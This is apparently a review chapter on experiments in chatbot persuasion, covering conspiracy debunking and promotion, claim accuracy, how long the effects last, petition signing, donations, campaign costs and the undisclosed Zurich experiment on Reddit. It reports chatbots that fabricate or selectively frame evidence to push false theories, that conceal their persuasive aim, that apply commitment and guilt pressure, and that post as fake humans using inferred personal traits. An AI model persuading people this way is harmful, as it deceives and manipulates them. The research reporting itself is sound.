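The argument also depends on the adviser being reliable, but ChatGPT contradicted itself on the trolley dilemmas. Deferring to such an adviser doesn't bring understanding or better decisions, and it doesn't meet Rawls's standard for a considered judgment.

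### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Factual beliefs allow a cleaner test because a fact-checker can establish which side has the better evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who gave a rating above 50.

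The chatbot received each person's evidence and rating, then tried to talk them out of the theory in three rounds lasting about eight minutes. A control group talked with it about something unrelated. The conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in the effect. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had gone back to their original belief.

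Some of these opinions were firmly held. Among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world, belief still fell by 5.8 points relative to the control group, although the interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4. Belief also fell for theories about the 2020 presidential election and the COVID-19 pandemic, where many Americans had strong political reasons not to change their minds.

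The article later needed a correction. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers told *Science* they had not applied their screening criteria consistently. They say a reanalysis supports the original findings, according to Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 they updated the article's public dataset, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected analysis includes 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still shows a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version, so some may have changed slightly.

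Belief fell by 20% on average, but most people still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, thinks the needs that draw people to such theories remain. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." The experiments can't rule this out, but the conversations should have failed if those needs made people immune to evidence, as some psychologists had supposed.

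A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. People therefore moved toward the truth after hearing claims that were almost all true. But nobody heard false claims, so these experiments do not show whether the truth of the claims made any difference.

Later experiments suggest that people respond to more than a bare verdict. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Some had a conversation in which a chatbot fact-checked their own claims, while others read a simple statement that the fraud theory was incorrect. The conversations reduced belief more than the statement did. In the moral experiments, by contrast, a bare recommendation was about as effective as one with reasons. The comparison is imperfect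 because a conversation also takes longer and responds to the person.

Tailoring these conversations to people's values instead of their information made no significant difference. The chatbot checked the facts in both versions, so the facts may account for most of the effect in each.

If chatbots change beliefs by presenting facts, debunking should be hardest when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines this situation. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the two experiments began soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could still counter conspiracy beliefs about the events among 1,514 Americans who held them. It did so partly by admitting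 when nobody yet knew the answer, and by asking people to examine how they had reached theirs. Good reasoning can evidently include pointing out that the evidence doesn't yet support a conclusion.

### Talking people into them

Costello and colleagues then made the missing comparison by having chatbots argue both for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Starting with uncertain people made the two directions of persuasion comparable, because firm believers and firm skeptics differ in many other ways. The researchers also fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false.

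The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o: one with its safeguards removed, the standard one, and the standard one with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows how far average belief moved, in points out of 100, and how many of the claims supporting the theories were false.

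| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were allowed to lie, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive than arguing against it. People moved about as far toward a false theory as away from one. They also rated the misleading chatbot more highly. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments 4.1 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.8 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they already found somewhat credible.

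The table omits GPT-5.2 because it complied in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in that group fell by 14 points. The model's training, rather than their own judgment, protected these participants.

The table offers little evidence that the models succeeded by telling spectacular lies. Claude told far fewer falsehoods than Grok or Gemini and was at least as persuasive, though this is only a hint because the models differ in other ways. Costello and colleagues also found that, in the two experiments without the accuracy instruction, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11 to 12 points.

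A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. For instance, it might truthfully tell someone that a government once ran secret medical experiments and leave her to draw a conclusion about a new vaccine. Someone who checked each statement would find no errors. The accuracy instruction therefore reduced the damage without eliminating it. The instruction worked partly because the model stopped arguing for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against it once it had started to list accurate facts. When the model kept arguing for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as the standard version.

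### Where truth may still have an advantage

Large changes were more common in the right direction. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds substantially. However, part of the gap may be due to the 100-point scale. Participants started at about 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

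After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Encouragingly, belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Because the belief collapsed so quickly once people heard the other side, it fails one of the tests of a considered view.

The fourth experiment does not show that true beliefs pass the same test. People who had heard the case against a theory kept their doubts after receiving a correction, but that correction dealt with the chatbot's false claims and did not argue for the theory. To compare the two kinds of belief fairly, the researchers would have had to follow a good debunking with a skilled argument for the conspiracy theory, which they would have had good ethical reasons not to do.

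The true side also had a larger effect on what people were willing to say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with either Claude or Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about claims they put their name to, which would mean they had some doubts that the belief rating did not capture.

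### How accurate persuasive chatbots are

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell the chatbots in the 707-issue experiments to lie, except in one group described below. They used a language model with web access to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

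Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Models seem to run out of accurate claims when they have to make many.

People still got more true information in total with the instruction. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with it and fewer than ten without it. At those rates, a participant got about 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones with the instruction, compared with at most about eight accurate and two inaccurate without it. Whether the instruction left participants better informed depends on whether they could tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

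Other ways of making models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.2 percentage points. That share was 12.5 points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the conversations designed to be as persuasive as possible, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

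This pattern could mean that false claims persuade better, or that models make more mistakes when they say more. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the second explanation is more likely. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive; the estimate was 0.7pp lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

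The fabrication test is weak evidence on its own, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. That increase is too small to show what effect more frequent lying would have. The conspiracy experiments are more informative, since several of those models did lie freely. They suggest that falsehoods are about as persuasive as truths, which is enough to cause harm.

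In the elections that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots that argued for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims in the United States, Canada and Poland, as Nature Asia reports in *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers had told the chatbots to rely on facts. In a commentary quoted there, Vargiu and Nai warn that such persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". Two voters who ask for the best case for their respective candidates may therefore receive evidence of different quality, even if neither they nor the campaigns intend it.

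### Whether listeners notice

Inaccurate claims would do less harm if people recognized them. In the expert contest, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between their answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, which means inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the differences in suspicion. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

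A single question after a conversation is a crude measure, because a participant might notice one false claim among 37 without calling her partner a liar. But other results also suggest that people did not discount the false claims. If they had, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total number of claims. Instead, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the total accounted for 89%.

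### Evidence or sheer volume

It is hard to tell from these findings whether people weigh the claims or respond only to their quantity, because someone who weighs every claim will also be moved further by more of them.

Suppose a woman thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false. A chatbot gives her five facts, and she judges that she would be 1.5 times as likely to see each one if the theory were true as if it were false. If the facts are independent, she should multiply her odds by 1.5 for each one. This raises her odds from 1 to about 7.6, and her confidence from 50% to 88%. Ten such facts would raise it to 98%.

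That calculation is correct only if the chatbot's claims depend on whether the theory is true. If it would have produced five impressive claims either way, by inventing them or choosing them selectively, she learns nothing about the theory from them and should have stayed at 50%. She reasoned well about each claim but misjudged how the chatbot came to present it. Her belief would then shift equally whether the theory was true or false, which is roughly what Costello and colleagues observed.

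Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. People are ignoring the content only in the third case, and the study's data can't show how common that is.

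Some results suggest that people don't respond only to the amount of argument they receive. When Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots stress that other people agreed, the number of claims rose but persuasion did not. Landes and colleagues kept their advice similar in length, and people moved away from it when the reasons were absurd. People therefore seem to notice whether a claim is relevant and plausible, which they can judge during the conversation. To find out whether it is true, they would have to look it up elsewhere.

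How far people take claims at face value depends partly on how much they trust the source. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while people who used AI often were harder to move. These groups may also differ in other ways, so trust may not be the cause. Debunking also worked when researchers presented the chatbot as a human expert, so it did not require trust in machines in particular.

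On factual questions, most of the evidence is consistent with people reasoning from what they hear without being able to check it. A person persuaded this way can explain her new view and apply it to other cases, abilities that Hills would find lacking in someone who merely defers. She may still be wrong, and her ability to give reasons will make the error harder for her to spot. Deference is more of a concern with moral advice, because recommendations without reasons also moved people. But the reasons given in those experiments were too thin to show whether a strong moral argument would have moved people further.

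## How long the changes last

Asking the same people again months later tests several explanations for a change in their views that an immediate answer leaves open. A participant who changes her answer to please a researcher has little reason to keep up the pretense months later, when she barely remembers the chat. A change caused by tiredness or a passing mood should also have gone by then. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention and a wish to give the expected answer can hardly explain effects that persist for months.

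How long a change lasts doesn't prove whether the person thought it through. A lasting change can come from deference or deceit. A voter may also weigh an argument carefully, change her mind, and then change it back when a colleague mentions something the chatbot left out.

### After one month

In the first of the 707-issue studies, Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for the ten issues taken from polls and 42% for the wider set. GPT-4o had moved attitudes by about 9 points in that study, so roughly 3 to 4 points were left. The figures cover only people who answered both times and exclude the more persuasive systems the researchers built later.

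Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, questioned their American participants again more than a month after the conversations about Harris and Trump. They concluded that about a third of the effect remained. Vargiu and Nai see this as evidence against the objection that the shifts were volatile and inconsequential.

The estimate of a third comes from a regression that uses each person's change just after the chat to predict the change still present at the follow-up:

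later change = a + b × immediate change + c × starting answer

The estimate of b was 0.34 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44), where 1 would mean that none of the change had faded and 0 that all of it had. The estimate fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that the 16% of participants who did not return had gone back to their starting answers.

Lin and colleagues used this method because a direct comparison between groups can easily miss a small remaining effect. In their simulations, the direct comparison found a significant effect at follow-up in 41% of scenarios, and the regression in 85%.

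However, b can be well above zero even if the chatbot has persuaded nobody. Suppose a woman whose usual answer is 50 carelessly gives 42 the first time and 50 on both later occasions. Her immediate change of 8 points seems to have lasted completely. Including the starting answer in the equation does not solve the problem, because a careless 42 is recorded the same way as a sincere one. If nobody were persuaded, and answers on any two occasions correlated at 0.8 with the same spread each time, b would be 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 0.44.

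The simulations could not detect this problem because they treated every immediate change as an effect of the conversation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that little else could have changed in the roughly eight minutes between the first two answers. That is a good reply to most rival explanations, but it does not address the possibility that some first answers were careless.

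Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. At the follow-up, the difference between people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot and those who had talked with the pro-Trump one was 26% of its original size and not significantly different from zero. A quarter of a two-to-three-point shift is less than one point, which a study of this size could easily miss.

The effects on how people said they would vote were also inconsistent. Just after the chat, the two groups differed by 3.1 percentage points in support for Harris and 2.2 in support for Trump. At the follow-up, the differences were 3.0 and 0.04. Nothing in the study's design explains why the Harris difference barely changed while the Trump difference nearly disappeared, so chance probably played a large part. The election study is compatible with a lasting effect, but it is weaker evidence for one than the 707-issue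 experiments.

### Five to ten months after the expert contest

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the expert contest to answer again. In the three studies of attitudes, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants (about 69%) did so, between five and ten months after their conversations (median ten). The table shows effects on attitudes relative to the control group, in percentage points. The immediate effects differ slightly from those given earlier because they cover only the conversations the researchers followed up.

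| | Just after the conversation | At the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that 14% of the AI's effect remained (dividing the rounded figures gives 15%). Only 5% of the human persuaders' effect remained, and that remainder could easily be zero.

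These shares are very uncertain. If the immediate effects are treated as exact, the intervals range from 3% to 26% of the immediate effect remaining for AI, and from 0% to 26% for the human persuaders. AI's effect did not appear to fade faster than the humans', but so little of either effect remained that the comparison was unlikely to detect a modest difference.

As with the immediate effects, the average doesn't show how individuals changed. If one person in seven kept the whole shift while the rest went back to their old opinions, the conversations lastingly changed the views of a minority.

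Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up, but they analyzed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate results, which left them less freedom to choose a favorable analysis. Participants who had talked with AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked with humans. The researchers also reweighted the data to correct for differences between those who returned and those who did not, and calculated how far unequal dropout could have distorted the result. AI's lead over the human persuaders remained in both checks. AI's effect relative to the control group is less certain because its interval comes close to zero.

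Fading matters less to a campaign that can choose when to talk to people. The effect of a conversation ten months before an election may be almost gone by polling day, but the effect of one in the final week would have had little time to fade. Fading matters more when judging whether people have formed considered views, because most of the average shift did not last.

### Why the results do not form one curve

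The researchers calculated these shares in different ways and studied different conversations, so the results (about 40% after one month and 14% after ten months) do not show a single decline in persuasion over time.

| Follow-up | Delay | Subject | Share left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 707-issue experiments | 1 month | British policy | 36% and 42% | Average effect of GPT-4o |
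| Election experiment | More than 1 month | Harris or Trump | 34% | Regression on individual changes |
| Election experiment | More than 1 month | Harris or Trump | 26% | Difference between random groups |
| Expert contest, AI only | 5 to 10 months | British policy | 14% | Average effect of several newer models |

The numbers do not fit a constant rate of fading. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. Fading may slow after the first few weeks, or the newer models may have produced more lasting changes. Each study had only one follow-up, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

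How long a change lasts may also depend on the subject. Reductions in conspiracy beliefs did not fade significantly over two months, and some shifts in moral judgments were still present after two weeks. To measure how the effects fade over time, researchers would need to give people the same kind of conversation and randomly assign them to follow-ups at different dates.

### Deep canvassing

The best-known example of durable persuasion by people is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about a voter's experiences, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla found that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in South Florida reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The conversations also increased support for a law against discrimination, and the increase persisted after the researchers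 showed voters opposing arguments.

Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments in 2020, on attitudes to unauthorized immigrants and transgender people. The effects again lasted for months but were small. In one experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect, while adding an exchange of personal stories reduced hostility to immigrants. Chatbots, by contrast, have persuaded people most effectively with facts, at least on questions of policy.

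Listening may not be what makes deep canvassing work. In the video study that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, a 2025 field experiment by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, careful listening did not increase persuasion.

These studies do not show whether a skilled canvasser's effect lasts longer than a chatbot's. The canvassing experiments measured prejudice as well as policy opinions, and the canvassers spoke to voters at their doors. The humans in the expert contest typed messages to paid volunteers, and the professional canvassers among them were fundraisers. Their failure to produce a detectable lasting effect is therefore weak evidence about deep canvassing.

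A chatbot told to use deep canvassing was less persuasive than one with only the basic instruction, but that comparison used answers given just after the chat. The one-month figures combine all the strategies, so they cannot show whether deep canvassing by a chatbot has a smaller but longer-lasting effect. Researchers could find out by measuring each strategy's later effects separately.

### Hearing the other side

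A considered view should also survive a good case against it. In a fair test, some participants would hear one chatbot argue for a policy and then an equally capable one argue against it. Others would hear only one side or neither.

Suppose average support for a policy is 50 without persuasion, 60 after the case for it and 40 after the case against it. If people who hear the case for and then the case against end up at 50, the two cases had about equal influence. If they end up near 40, the objections removed most of the first conversation's effect. If they stay near 60, the first conversation made them resistant to the other side, either because they understood the issue better or because they trusted the first chatbot too much to listen. Asking them to answer the objections would help show which explanation is right.

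Researchers do not appear to have run this test on political or moral views that people acquired from a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments, where belief fell below its starting level after a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Arguing honestly against a policy is a different task, because both sides may have good arguments.

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), researchers had people argue with a chatbot, defending either their own side of a political issue or the opposing one. The chatbot began by stating its position provocatively and challenging them to rebut it. At the end, it commented on the merits of their arguments and invited them to reflect. The researchers also measured whether participants moved toward the position they had first opposed.

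Participants who defended their own side in this study had to answer opposing arguments they might otherwise have avoided. Because no chatbot had changed their minds beforehand, the experiment can test whether such a debate changes existing opinions, but not whether opinions acquired from a chatbot would survive one.

Participants in the follow-up studies presumably met opposing arguments in everyday life. The Americans in the election experiment, for example, were living through a presidential campaign. As soon as their session ended, Lin and colleagues also told them that the AI had been instructed to persuade them and was not impartial, and referred them to news and fact-checking sources. Any effect that lasted did so despite this warning. But nobody controlled what participants heard over the following month, so the effects could have faded because of good counterarguments, the warning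 or forgetting.

### Repeated conversations

Many people talk with the same assistant every week, so the effect of one conversation may be a poor guide to long-term influence. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. Participants in their attitude studies averaged about four conversations each, but each conversation within a study covered a different issue. The results therefore do not show what happens when a chatbot repeats the same argument across conversations.

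Repetition could offset much of the fading. If a monthly conversation always added 10 points, and 40% of the total shift survived until the next one, the shift just after each of the first three conversations would be 10, 14 and 15.6 points. It would eventually level off at about 16.7 points just after each conversation and 6.7 just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful if the chatbot has run out of new facts.

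*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that could help test that assumption. The study recruited 770 adults, chosen to reflect the Italian population, and randomly assigned each to one of four language models. Each participant discussed the same subject with the same model in four weekly sessions, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The dataset contains more than 30,000 conversational turns and measures of persuasion from every session.

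With these data, researchers can examine whether later sessions move people less than earlier ones and whether trust in the model grows. Measuring the total effect of repeated persuasion would also require a comparison group that had four neutral conversations. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over paid human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on, which is one reason to expect diminishing returns. But quiz takers could notice when Claude had argued for an answer they were confident was wrong, and that is much harder when the subject is a tax or a candidate.

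## Whether the effects reach actions and ordinary life

Researchers have begun to measure actions as well as attitudes, because people who worry about persuasive AI mostly worry about what it will lead others to do, such as vote differently. Actions also require more of a participant. Signing a petition in her own name or giving away part of her pay involves at least a small sacrifice, while reporting an attitude on a slider involves none, and nobody outside the study learns her answer. Researchers have also tried to find out how many people would talk politics with a chatbot without being paid.

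### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on whether chatbots could persuade British adults to sign real petitions. The first had 8,000 participants in September 2025, and the second had 9,950 in March 2026. The petitions included calls to protect trees, to let asylum seekers work, and to end the suffering of mother pigs. The researchers told models such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to sign without revealing this aim. The conversations averaged seven minutes. A control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as artificial sweeteners.

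Participants who said they were willing to sign a petition could open a separate page, where they entered their full name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization, and pressed a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step as having signed. Talking with the persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and by 19.7 points in the 2026 one. The researchers changed the instructions and some of the petitions between the two experiments, so the larger increase is not evidence that AI became more persuasive in those six months.

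In the 2025 experiment, participants also received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organization behind the petition. Those who had talked about the petition gave 8p more on average than the control group. The effect was weakest on the most tedious task, in which participants could raise money for the organization by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked about the petition made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and the difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

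A few participants may have signed to please the researchers, but giving a campaign group their real name and email address is a lot to do just to be polite. Signing is still a smaller commitment than most political action, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results may not hold for weightier behavior, such as getting vaccinated.

### Changing minds and mobilizing supporters

How much a chatbot increased support for a petition was barely correlated with how much it increased signing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two effects across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the 2025 experiment and found a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the 2026 experiment, it was 0.18.

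The researchers describe the two effects as uncorrelated, but there are too few groups to establish that. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.55 across the 15 combinations and from −0.60 to 0.79 across the eight strategies. The study could have missed a fairly strong relationship, especially since the strategies produced similar numbers of signatures.

The results of telling the model to give information about the issue are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the 2025 experiment, this instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the 2026 experiment, the same instruction was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

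| Strategy in the 2026 experiment | Increase in signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely from all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person from small agreements to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The likely reason is that the chatbots affected two groups differently. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from participants who had. Someone who already thinks that sows suffer on farms does not need more facts about farming, but may never have come across a petition about it. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act mobilization, as distinct from persuasion.

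An extra signature is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has changed anyone's mind. The chatbot may have only helped someone act on a considered view she had held for years. Some less benign strategies put pressure on people without giving them any new reason to think the petition was right. One had the model get people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act, and another led them through a series of increasing commitments until refusing would look inconsistent.

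The finding also limits what a campaign can learn from the 707-issue experiments, which ranked strategies by their effect on attitudes. A campaign should probably supply facts to win over opponents, but other methods may work as well or better for getting its own supporters to turn out.

### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth study comparing AI with expert persuaders was about money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose staff had just done worse than AI at changing attitudes to policy. This time they had the advantage of a familiar cause, as the firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

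The 2,888 participants each talked by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers had told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity, so each percentage point equals a penny.

| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95% interval |
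|---|---|---|
| AI against control | +21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers against control | +6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI against canvassers | +14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The researchers summarize this by saying that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from about 2p to 12p. The gap of nearly 15p between Claude and the canvassers is much better established. Claude persuaded slightly more people to give than the canvassers did (6 more in every 100), and those who gave donated 13p more.

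These participants gave away money they had received for taking part in the study. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each, presumably from their own money and in person. The study therefore shows that Claude was better at getting small gifts by text, the easiest setting for a language model, but a charity could not use it to decide whether to dismiss its street fundraisers.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision, and the gap between them had shrunk to 1.4p (95% interval −2.2p to 5.0p). This matters little to the charity, which keeps the money from the first round, but it suggests that most donors had responded to a request rather than become lasting supporters of the cause.

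### Getting people to start the conversation

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion of voters into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments with chatbots usually measure only acceptance, because researchers pay people to receive the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

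They first compared chatbots with videos in two experiments with 10,417 people and found them about equally persuasive. In one, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the group's later study, described in an earlier section, newer models did better than a video on this issue.

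The researchers then tried to get people to talk with a chatbot outside an experiment. They spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. When they offered $1 to anyone who took part, they got 102. They estimated the cost of a lasting change of opinion by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading that person. For participants recruited through Prolific, for example, the estimate is $2.39 ÷ 0.05, or about $48.

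| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper here only because of the figures in the third column. A video advertisement has less effect on someone waiting for a YouTube clip than on someone paid to watch it closely, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. With the median answer, the advertisement would change 0.7 people in 100 at a cost of about $7 each, and the chatbots would be roughly seven to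 ten times as expensive as the advertisement.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They also found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta, so the chatbot's real effect is probably below 5 points. A better model would not close the gap by itself, since a chatbot that was 50% more persuasive would still cost between $32 and $49 per person. The researchers also describe their estimates in terms of votes, but they counted people who support a tuition policy, and a vote for a candidate is much harder to change.

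Reaching enough people is a further obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000. The researchers consider this an upper bound, because people respond more readily to a university than to most advertisers. They expected a month of YouTube advertising to persuade 21,000 people, but using the experts' median answer raises that estimate to about 294,000. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking with all of them would persuade about 5,500.

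These numbers support Simon and Altay's argument that attention is scarce, at least for a chatbot that a campaign has to advertise. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that online content in general varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. For example, a message that convinces one viewer in 1,000 but reaches ten million people would change 10,000 minds, ten times as many as a chatbot that convinces one in ten of its 10,000 users.

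The argument is weaker for text messaging. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and volunteers use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters. An AI could take over the volunteers' side without voters having to visit a new website. But these conversations are probably much shorter than the 14 minutes people spent in the expert contest, which leaves less room for facts.

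### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The best-known attempt to test AI persuasion in ordinary life involved people who did not know they were being studied. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there from more than 30 accounts that appeared to belong to people.

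The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the researchers' method. They randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalized replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and had a language model pick the best in a knockout tournament. It posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

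| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers claimed that AI had surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness, and they placed the personalized replies in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular users. The people receiving the replies were unpaid. They had chosen the subject themselves and presumably cared about it more than most survey participants care about a randomly assigned policy.

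The comparison with people is still much weaker than one from a controlled experiment. The researchers randomized which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether a human or an AI replied. The human replies include hurried and careless ones, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If the three groups of AI replies were about equal in size, they earned roughly 70 deltas in total. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the success rate would be 6.6% instead of about 15%, which is still above the human rate but by a much smaller margin.

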